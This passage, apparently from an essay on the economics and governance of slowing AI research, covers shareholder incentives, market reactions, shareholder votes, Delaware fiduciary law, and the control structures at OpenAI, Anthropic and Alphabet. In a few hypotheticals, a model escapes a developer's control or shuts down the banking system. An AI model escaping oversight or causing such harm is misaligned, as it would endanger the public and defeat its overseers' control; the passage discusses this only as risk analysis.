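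Finally, an investor who is willing to give up money for safety has no reason to do so alone, because if she sells her 100 shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, somebody else buys them and the research continues. Hart and Zingales therefore assume that people pay full price for shares in a company whose conduct they would vote against.

A takeover can undo shareholders' good intentions. Suppose a company is worth $100 if it stays clean and $150 if it turns dirty, and a buyer who cares only about money offers a price between the two. Each small shareholder knows that his own decision almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so he accepts the money. The bid succeeds even if most shareholders would have voted against it. Nobody has an incentive to do the reverse, because a buyer who paid $150 for a dirty company and cleaned it up would own a company worth $100. Hart and Zingales call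 the result "amoral drift". US law has since made such coercive bids difficult, but Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because many directors and fund managers mistakenly believe that the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

Hart and Zingales recommend shareholder votes on company policy as a remedy. A vote matters only when it decides the outcome, so they assume that shareholders will each vote as if their own vote were decisive. This assumption may be optimistic about people who own a few shares through a pension fund and never see a ballot.

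*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tests whether the shares most exposed to AI risks earn higher average returns, as they should if investors dislike that exposure and need higher returns to accept it. Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk and measured how each company's shares responded to unexpected changes in the coverage. Only the "misinformation" category had a reliable effect. The shares that rose most when its coverage unexpectedly increased earned about half a percentage point more per month than those that rose least, after adjusting for other known influences.

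The category's name is misleading because its peaks mostly came from news about AI laws and policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act. Investors seem to have wanted compensation for uncertainty about regulation. Shen could not get a usable measure of AI safety failures from the news coverage, and so could not test whether investors take them into account.

### Which owners would gain

The formula above covers harm to outsiders, but an AI catastrophe could kill the shareholders too, so even a shareholder who cares about nobody else might want a slowdown.

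Suppose a slowdown would cut the value of an owner's shares by 10% and her risk of death by half a percentage point. If she values her life at $10 million, the extra safety is worth $50,000 to her. She therefore gains from the slowdown if she owns less than $500,000 of shares and loses if she owns more.

This assumes everyone puts the same value on survival. Richer people generally pay more to avoid danger, but economists' estimates differ on whether the amount rises faster or slower than wealth. There is good reason to expect a large difference. A multimillionaire's last million adds little to her enjoyment of life, so she should readily give it up to live longer. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that wealth is proportional to shareholdings and that an owner of $500,000 values her life at $10 million.

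| Shares owned | Loss from the slowdown | Value of extra safety, same for everyone | Value of extra safety, rising with the square root of wealth | Value of extra safety, rising in proportion to wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $15,800 | $5,000 |
| $500,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $5 million | $500,000 | $50,000 | $158,000 | $500,000 |

In the last column, every owner breaks even. If the value of survival rose faster than wealth, the richest owners would gain the most and the smallest owners would lose.

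Extinction would also kill the owner's family. If she values the lives of her husband and two children as highly as her own, the slowdown is worth $200,000 to her, and she gains from it unless she owns more than $2 million of shares.

These numbers are invented. An owner's beliefs about the risk matter at least as much as her wealth. If the slowdown reduced the risk by only a twentieth of a percentage point, the break-even holding would fall from $500,000 to $50,000. An owner who agreed with LeCun that there is no danger of extinction would expect the slowdown to cost her money, however small her holding.

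Most owners could gain from a slowdown and still lose a vote on it, because votes are allocated by shares. Suppose 90 owners of a company hold $100,000 each and 10 hold $10 million each. If a slowdown cuts the value of their shares by 10% and everyone values the survival benefit at $50,000, each of the 90 gains $40,000 and each of the 10 loses $950,000. The 10 have 92% of the votes, so they can block it. People who own no shares would gain the full $50,000 each, but they have no vote.

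### Owners of the whole market

Many people own shares through index funds, which buy a slice of nearly every listed company, so they have less interest in which firm wins a race. In the worked example of a race between three firms, a firm that sped up alone gained about $87 billion in expected value, but its two rivals together lost about $117 billion. Somebody who owned all three firms would want every firm to hold back, because she would have $1 trillion if none sped up, $970 billion if one did and $910 billion if all did.

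She would also care about damage to the rest of her portfolio. If an AI model shut down the banking system, she would lose money on her bank shares as well as her stake in the model's developer, while the developer's other shareholders might lose only their stake in it.

However, the same owner holds shares in chip makers, which sell more when AI companies race, and in thousands of businesses that hope to use better models. If those gains exceed the expected damage, she should favour speed. She should also favour it in Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case, where firms earn more in total by racing. Common ownership has another drawback, according to Hart and Zingales. Companies with the same owners may also stop competing on price, without making an agreement that antitrust law could punish.

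Norway's sovereign wealth fund is a useful test because the country's whole population owns it. The fund holds more than $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, according to Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026). That is roughly $360,000 per person, below the break-even point of $500,000. A slowdown that cut the fund's value by 10% would cost Norwegians $200 billion, but lowering their risk of death by half a percentage point would be worth $280 billion to them. If the slowdown cut only the value of the fund's technology investments by 10%, the cost would be about $46 billion.

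A severe market reaction would reverse the result. The fund's own analysis suggests that a broad fall in AI shares could cut its value by a third, according to Realtid's *Oljefonden på hal is*. If a slowdown caused such a crash, Norwegians would lose about $670 billion, more than twice the value of the extra safety. The fund could not easily avoid this by selling first, because the government requires it to keep its holdings close to the overall market. Technology made up 32% of its shares in mid-2026, up from about 20% five years earlier.

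### How share prices reacted to slowdown news

Over a weekend in September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. That Monday, 14 September, shares in three chipmakers fell, Nvidia's by 3%, AMD's by 4% and Intel's by 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. Shares in SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 11%. On 30 November, when Anthropic announced it would delay training its next model, its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, WPXI reported.

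Slower research may hurt the companies that supply AI developers and benefit the developers, because a developer that trains more slowly buys less compute but can keep selling its existing models. *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, a note to clients from the asset manager Invesco, described better models as one of two main sources of demand for compute, along with wider use of AI. A slowdown would threaten the first source, though Invesco expected only a brief disturbance and doubted that developers were serious about slowing down.

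But there was other news on both days. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which by itself could explain SoftBank's fall. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the weekend before Anthropic's announcement, there were rumours that the company had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, but investors may have bought shares in case they were true. Nolan also reported that the shares were up only about 7% when the market opened, so more than half of the day's rise came later.

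A price change also depends on how likely investors think a slowdown is. Suppose Nvidia's 3% fall was entirely due to the slowdown news. If investors had raised their estimate of the chance of a real slowdown by 10 percentage points, the fall implies that a slowdown would cost Nvidia 30% of its value. If they had raised it by 50 points, the implied cost is 6%. Several analysts expected almost no effect. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that there would not be "a material slowdown".

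Even a clean measurement would show only how investors expected a slowdown to affect profits, not whether they wanted one. An owner who welcomed a slowdown for her children's sake would still pay less for Nvidia shares if she expected the company to sell fewer chips. Anthropic's investors might have bought shares because they thought a delay would prevent a costly accident, or that the company was far enough ahead to withstand one. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, argued that slowing down helps established AI companies because "competition is coming up fast", according to Asianet Newsable. If he is right, a developer's shares could rise on news of a slowdown even if none of its owners cared about safety.

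Event studies can solve some of these problems. Researchers estimate how a share normally moves with the market, subtract that movement from its return around an event, and average the results over many events so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applied this method to 29 releases of frontier models. In the three trading days around a release, shares in the companies most exposed to AI outperformed those in the least exposed by about 1.1 percentage points. This suggests that faster progress benefits the owners of AI-exposed companies as a group.

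The release of a new AI model is not always good for every developer's shareholders. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compared how markets reacted to two cheap and capable Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Shares in Zhipu AI, a competing Chinese developer, fell 35.1% after the release of Kimi K3, while larger competitors such as Alibaba and Tencent had no significant losses. Choosing which dates to measure takes a lot of judgement, because prices reacted to Kimi K3 almost at once but took about a week to react to DeepSeek R1, and there was plenty of other news in both periods.

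There have been too few slowdown announcements to average in this way. Researchers could not even estimate how Anthropic's shares normally move, because the shares had been trading for only 11 days.

### What shareholders have voted on

Votes are more direct evidence of what owners want, since a shareholder can support a proposal that would lower profits. In the United States, shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, but most are requests that the board may ignore even if they pass.

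None of the proposals on Alphabet's and Meta's 2026 ballots or Microsoft's 2025 ballot asked the company to slow capability research. Most of the AI proposals asked for reports. The results below come from Microsoft (2025) and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of Alphabet's filings. Votes are in millions.

| Meeting | Proposal | For | Against | Support | Estimate without Alphabet's ten-vote shares |
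|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use and AI development | 185 | 12,131 | 1.5% | 4.6% |
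| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on human rights due diligence | 1,337 | 3,738 | 26.3% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 684 | 4,436 | 13.4% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 448 | 4,671 | 8.8% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on censorship in generative AI | 36 | 5,104 | 0.7% | – |

The last column matters because Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares that carry ten votes each. Together they hold about 53% of the votes, so no proposal can pass without the support of at least one of them. Alphabet does not publish separate results for each type of share, so the estimates assume that every holder of ten-vote shares sided with the board.

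At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes, a proposal on oversight of AI data received 10.2% support in 2026. Without Zuckerberg's shares, it would have received 32.9%, according to the newsletter post *Meta AGM Results*. A proposal about data protection and AI chatbots received 6.6% and would have received 21.3% without his shares.

The founders' votes make discontent among other shareholders look much smaller than it is, but all the AI proposals would have failed even without those votes. The proposal to give every share one vote failed because of the founders. It received 31% at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta, and would have received about 96% and 85% without their votes.

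Support among Amazon's shareholders for a report on how AI and data centres would affect the company's emissions targets fell from 20.1% in 2025 to 18.4% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. A proposal for an AI advisory council focused on workers received 0.001%. In 2025, Amazon's shareholders also rejected a call for stronger board oversight of AI's risks to human rights, GeekWire reported.

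Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The proposals changed from year to year, so this does not prove that the same shareholders became less worried. Glass Lewis also thinks that investors are reluctant to tell a board how to organise its oversight unless something has clearly gone wrong.

A proposal can have some effect without passing. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on its audit committee. Microsoft shareholders are due to vote again on 8 December 2026 on the human rights proposal, which concerns whether customers such as armed forces are misusing the company's AI and cloud services. The proposal's 56 sponsors own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, almost four times as much as the previous year's sponsors, according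 to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

Shareholders may soon find it harder to get proposals onto the ballot. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) proposes to abolish the federal rule on when companies must include shareholder proposals. State law and each company's own rules would decide instead. Microsoft has agreed to keep its current eligibility thresholds for one more year, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

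The regulator had already stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of those went to a vote.

### Where the large funds stand

Fund managers cast most of these votes on behalf of other people. If owners of the whole market prefer caution, the largest index managers should be the first to ask for it. But none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies, according to *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a report by Majority Action, which campaigns for investors to use their votes. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have also become less willing to support environmental and social proposals.

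After the Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, warned that tighter AI regulation could push the US economy into recession and that freezing data-centre construction for political reasons would be a mistake, according to 凤凰网's *贝莱德CEO芬克：收紧AI监管或拖累美国经济，冻结数据中心建设是错棋* (2026). In March he had said he worried more about the United States "losing to China" than about companies overspending on AI, as reported in Semafor's *BlackRock CEO Fink predicts AI ‘bankruptcies’* (2026).

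Some smaller funds have adopted policies on AI. San Francisco's public pension fund may vote against directors if poor oversight of AI has done material harm to shareholders, and Vermont's pension fund has a similar rule. Such policies cannot prevent an extinction, because they apply only after the harm has happened. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, also considers harm to society. It may vote against the responsible director after an "egregious social impact". Its policy lists discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations, emissions and job losses, but not a loss of control over AI.

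Norway's fund has come closest to acknowledging the larger danger. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, the fund's statement of its views, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho wrote that AI is likely to bring "severe and uncharted risks" as well as great opportunities. The fund expects boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop AI and to assess the risks to people and society, but it has not asked them to slow down. In September 2026 its managers advised the Norwegian government against capping the fund's investments in any company or sector.

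This is evidence against the idea that owning the whole market makes investors cautious, at least about the speed of AI research. It is weaker evidence about the people whose money the funds manage, because BlackRock has its own interest in the AI boom. It formed a $30 billion AI investment fund with Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, according to Mediafax's *Șeful BlackRock avertizează că inteligența artificială riscă să adâncească inegalitățile*. One of its infrastructure businesses also led a $40 billion purchase of a data-centre company, according to Bloomberg's *AI threatens to leave masses behind unless they invest*. A client with $100,000 in a BlackRock index fund would gain $40,000 from the slowdown in the worked example, even though Fink opposes policies that might cause one.

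## Who inside an AI company can stop its research

Even if every BlackRock client wanted slower research, they could not order an AI company to slow down. Shareholders act through control rights, the legal powers to choose directors and to approve or block decisions. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, these rights depend mainly on the law of Delaware, where all three are incorporated. Delaware law puts the board of directors in charge. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it can cancel a training run.

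Shareholders normally elect the directors every year, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove them early. Shareholders also vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, the company's founding document, but the board has to propose these first, so shareholders can only block them. Shareholders can write bylaws without the board's help, but the Delaware Supreme Court held in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008) that bylaws should govern how directors make decisions, not what they decide. A bylaw that ordered a board to stop capability research would probably be invalid. Shareholders who cannot persuade the directors to stop the research therefore have to replace them.

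### May a board give up profit?

A director has two main fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires her to inform herself before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires her to act in good faith and put the company's interests above her own. When a shareholder sues over a decision, Delaware judges apply the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors met both duties, and they do not ask whether the decision was wise unless the shareholder can show that the directors breached one.

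A board has wide freedom to slow research. The directors could reason that an accident would bring lawsuits, drive away customers or provoke harsh regulation. In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), Time's directors pressed on with their own merger plan although shareholders could have made more money at once by selling to Paramount. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed it because directors need not abandon a long-term plan for a short-term gain.

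A board can lose this protection by being too frank about its motives. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled the classified-advertising site Craigslist, wanted to protect its community culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down one of the measures they took to do so. He held that directors of a for-profit company may not adopt a policy openly aimed at not maximising its value for shareholders. An AI company's board would therefore be safer justifying a slowdown as a way to avoid a ruinous accident than as a sacrifice of profit for humanity. The two reasons coincide if the danger is extinction, since no company would survive it. A slowdown is harder to justify when the danger is to outsiders and the company would survive.

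Delaware courts have also developed a duty for directors to oversee known dangers, beginning with the *Caremark* case of 1996. A board can be liable if it sets up no system for learning about serious problems, or if it ignores the system's warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead after three people died from eating Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream. The company's board had no regular process for discussing food safety. The directors of an AI company who never discussed how they might lose control of a model could face a similar claim.

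But this duty mostly concerns breaches of the law. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen the bank's losses on risky mortgages, because taking business risks is part of a director's job. A board that hears a warning about a dangerous but legal training run, discusses it seriously and goes ahead has probably done its duty. The director in the earlier example therefore had to consider the head of safety's warning, but she could still vote to train the model.

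Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors can therefore slow research for humanity's sake without arguing that this will eventually increase profit. Delaware law protects such a decision if the directors are well informed and have no conflict of interest, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it.

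The law protects directors who choose faster research as much as those who choose caution, provided they sincerely believe that it will benefit humanity. Directors must consider the public's interests when they balance competing ones, but only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce this. In a listed company, those shareholders need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November, $2 million bought about 18,800 shares.

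A board may lawfully give up profit to slow research. Shareholders cannot get a court to order or forbid a slowdown merely because they disagree with the directors. But whoever holds a majority of the votes can usually choose new directors who will decide differently.

| Type of company | May the board give up profit to slow research? | Can shareholders make it slow down? | Can shareholders stop it from slowing down? |
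|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company with many owners | Yes, if the directors honestly believe it serves the company in the long run | Only by electing other directors | By electing other directors, or in court if the board was disloyal or badly informed, or openly rejected profit as a goal |
| Public benefit corporation with many owners | Yes, for the public's sake as well | By electing other directors; a lawsuit over the balance is possible but unlikely to succeed | By electing other directors; a lawsuit over the balance is possible but unlikely to succeed |
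| Founder-controlled company | Yes, under the rules for whichever of the two types it is | The founder can, by replacing directors; other shareholders cannot | The founder can, by replacing directors; other shareholders can only sue |

These answers apply when ordinary shareholders or the founder elect the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some or all of the power to elect directors to somebody else.

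Shareholders with diversified portfolios have no special claim on directors either. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder with such a portfolio argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage the company did to his other investments. A Delaware judge dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that particular company. An index-fund investor may well be better off if every AI company slows down, but she cannot sue one of them for not slowing down.

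### OpenAI: a board without its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary, but the non-profit's board still controlled everything, and its duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. Investors could not vote for directors. When the directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, neither Microsoft nor anyone else had a legal right to stop them.

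OpenAI's investors and staff were able to put pressure on the board after it fired Sam Altman in 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, an OpenAI investor that had offered to hire them. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted against Altman, signed it. If the board had held firm, it might have kept control of the company but lost almost all of its staff.

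OpenAI's next board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the directors had fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. The firing was therefore an imperfect test of whether a board can stop dangerous research. The directors had said publicly that Altman was not consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. Employees might have been more willing to side with a board that had described a specific danger.

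In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to block the plan. They negotiated conditions instead:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
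- On matters of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to and including halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and within a year at least one other Foundation director must also be independent of the company's board.

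The second condition goes further than ordinary benefit-corporation law, which requires directors to balance profit against safety. The third gives the committee an explicit power to halt releases, but not to halt training or the use of a model inside the company, which is where much of the danger may arise. The company's directors could stop those too, and the Foundation could replace directors who refused.

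It is unclear whether the Foundation would ever do this. According to Fortune (2026), Altman selected the current board, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so a director who wanted to overrule the company would usually be opposing a board he belongs to. Fried, a governance scholar whom Fortune interviewed, thinks the directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, but does not expect them to do anything drastic soon. He worries that in the distant future, less congenial successors could have the same powers, though people concerned about reckless research might find that possibility reassuring. Critics noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, a change Fried considers less important than it looks.

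Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The restructuring stood, and Musk got less from OpenAI by going to trial than the attorneys general had by negotiating.

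### Anthropic: founders, trust and shareholders

Anthropic tried to settle in advance who would win such a conflict. It has been a public benefit corporation since its early years, and it gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose some of its directors. It later went public, and by 20 November 2026 the company and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion in total.

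The prospectus describes five classes of shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains who holds them.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus Anthropic's own charitable fund | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
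| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Choosing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

The founders keep 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, but Dario Amodei cannot decide alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their 50.1% generally follows the split among Class A voters, and only then could the public's votes decide the outcome.

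The founders also own ordinary shares. After the sale, each had about 3.2% of Class A, which gives each another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Voting together, the seven would have about 61%. At $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth roughly $20 billion. A slowdown that cut the price by 10% would cost each founder $2 billion on paper, or about $400 million if they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their shares. They are much richer than the owners in the earlier examples, so whether they would accept a slowdown depends heavily on how much they care about safety.

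### What the trust can do

The trust has five seats, four of them filled. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect their own successors. thezvi thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

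According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust directly elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the shareholders, which in practice means the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Most accounts say instead that the trust elects four of the seven.

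If the trustees decided that a planned training run was too dangerous, they could not cancel it or dismiss Amodei, because their power is over the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could replace their three directors with people who would vote against the run, but they would still need a fourth vote. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trust could not replace him without the committee's consent. The trust can therefore stop a company decision only if its directors win the vote, a condition missing from the description of its power in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

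After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each person has pledged to charity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that employees lose this stock if they go to work for a rival. A researcher who left for a competitor in protest would therefore lose her say in any later dispute between the founders and the trust.

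Outsiders had suspected for years that the trust was weaker than it looked. When Anthropic created it, large enough majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' agreement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a lawyers' account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presented this as a safeguard for shareholders, with the required majority growing as the technology became more powerful. The online post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treated the same provision as a reason for doubt. As late as October 2026, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, could find no override in the company's charter and guessed that it was in the trust's agreement, which was then secret. Anthropic published that agreement with the prospectus later that month.

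The trust should become stronger when the founders leave. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, once the number of remaining founders has stayed below three for 90 days in a row, the company waits another 450 days and then takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust's share has no end date. But if AI advances as fast as Anthropic's leaders expect, the most dangerous decisions will come while the founders are still there and the trust is at its weakest.

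### What Anthropic told investors, and what it owes

Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its leaders may make decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the shares' value, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported. It also warned that it might delay or abandon business opportunities. These warnings make it harder for a shareholder to complain later that the company misled her, and they go well beyond anything Craigslist's directors could have relied on. They allow Anthropic to slow down without committing it to do so.

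Other parts of the prospectus suggest that Anthropic will move quickly. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company's main business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic also does not intend to pace its research alone. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei sounded more willing to slow down. He promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later, the company delayed its next training run by at least six weeks.

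How long Anthropic could afford to wait depends partly on its spending commitments. By early November it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* gives a lower total, roughly $500 billion, for the deals that Anthropic cannot cancel.

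At the end of September, before the share sale, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice its computing bills for the next year. It would also keep earning during a pause in research, because it could use the same machines to serve customers. A delay of six weeks, or even a year, should not bankrupt it.

A long stop would be much harder. If Anthropic paid the remaining $825.6 billion evenly over nine years, it would owe about $92 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at the same rate. It would have to increase its revenue by more than a third to pay for computing alone, and customers may switch to a rival's better model during the stop.

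Some of Anthropic's financing also rewards growth. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's funding depends partly on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes on. The chip maker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for its chips. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued during a breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt. If Anthropic used the full amount, it would owe almost $4 billion more after a year at the lower rate. Google and Amazon have no ordinary votes at Anthropic, but a slowdown could still reduce the funding it gets from them.

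### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

None of these three is a public benefit corporation or has an outside trust. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of Alphabet's votes, so they can replace its board if they agree. Alphabet wholly owns Google DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis can recommend that DeepMind stop a project, but Alphabet's chief executive and board can overrule him.

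At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can stop research without anyone else's agreement because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes. Other shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about harm to children, according to The Straits Times. Those shareholders had identified a real danger early but could not make the board act on it.

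Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. SpaceX is a Texas company, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to hold as much as 3% of the shares before they can sue on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's listing price, 3% was worth about $53 billion. A controlling shareholder can also abandon a company's stated purpose. xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada until it gave up the status in 2024.

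### Would the people in control use their power?

The case for founder control is that it lets a company turn down money. The kind of takeover Hart and Zingales feared cannot happen to Anthropic while the founders keep the Class F share, and no hedge fund can threaten to replace the directors after a six-week delay. If the founders are right about the danger and mean what they say, control by ordinary shareholders would probably have made the company less safe.

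The argument against this arrangement is that it also protects founders who are wrong. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety, and called this a governance issue. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by HeadTopics, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly. So far there has been no public case in which Anthropic's trust wanted to stop and the founders wanted to continue. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik considers the outcome of such a dispute one of the murkier parts of the design.

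Some people in AI safety think the legal structure hardly matters, because any board would stop if it understood the danger. They imagine Hassabis telling Alphabet's directors that the next model has a 50% chance of escaping DeepMind's control, and that an escape would have a 50% chance of causing human extinction within five years. Going ahead would mean a 25% chance of extinction, a 25% chance of a smaller catastrophe, and a 50% chance of becoming the most powerful company in history. On this view, the directors would halt the project even if they expected OpenAI to continue, because extinction would kill them and their families too. Governments might then do more good by improving the information that boards receive than by threatening them.

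Delaware law would let the directors stop the research, since a one-in-four chance of extinction carries the same chance of losing the whole company. Page and Brin could still replace the directors, but both men would have the same reasons to be afraid.

Directors are unlikely ever to hear a clear warning that a training run is dangerous. Engineers may disagree about the risk, or their doubts may never reach the board. No single run may look like the dangerous one, and the board may have only days to decide. The directors of the most confident company would be the least likely to stop, even if their confidence came from a mistake. Actual estimates of the risk are also often closer to 10% or 1% than to 25%, and are spread over years and several companies.

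Fear for their own lives would also give the directors less reason to stop if, like the players in Tan's model, they expected a rival to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. If OpenAI were a month behind DeepMind, cancelling DeepMind's project might give everyone only another month to live.

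## What governments gain and lose by curbing AI research

A government could order every AI developer in its country to slow down at the same time. DeepMind's directors could then stop a dangerous project without worrying that OpenAI would carry on, although they might still worry about developers abroad.

If the danger is real, a country could gain a great deal by ordering a slowdown in AI research. Suppose the slowdown would cut the chance of human extinction by half a percentage point. In the United States, which has 340 million people, that would prevent 1.7 million expected deaths. At $10 million per life, the benefit would be $17 trillion, more than half of the country's annual output.

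A US government that counted only American lives would ignore about 96% of the deaths it could prevent, and smaller countries that counted only their own citizens' lives would ignore an even larger share. The Netherlands could slow AI research worldwide because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Dutch are about 0.2% of humanity, so nearly all the benefit would go to foreigners, while ASML would lose sales.

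The officials who decide do not receive the $17 trillion either. They have more immediate things to gain and lose.

### Power, money and votes

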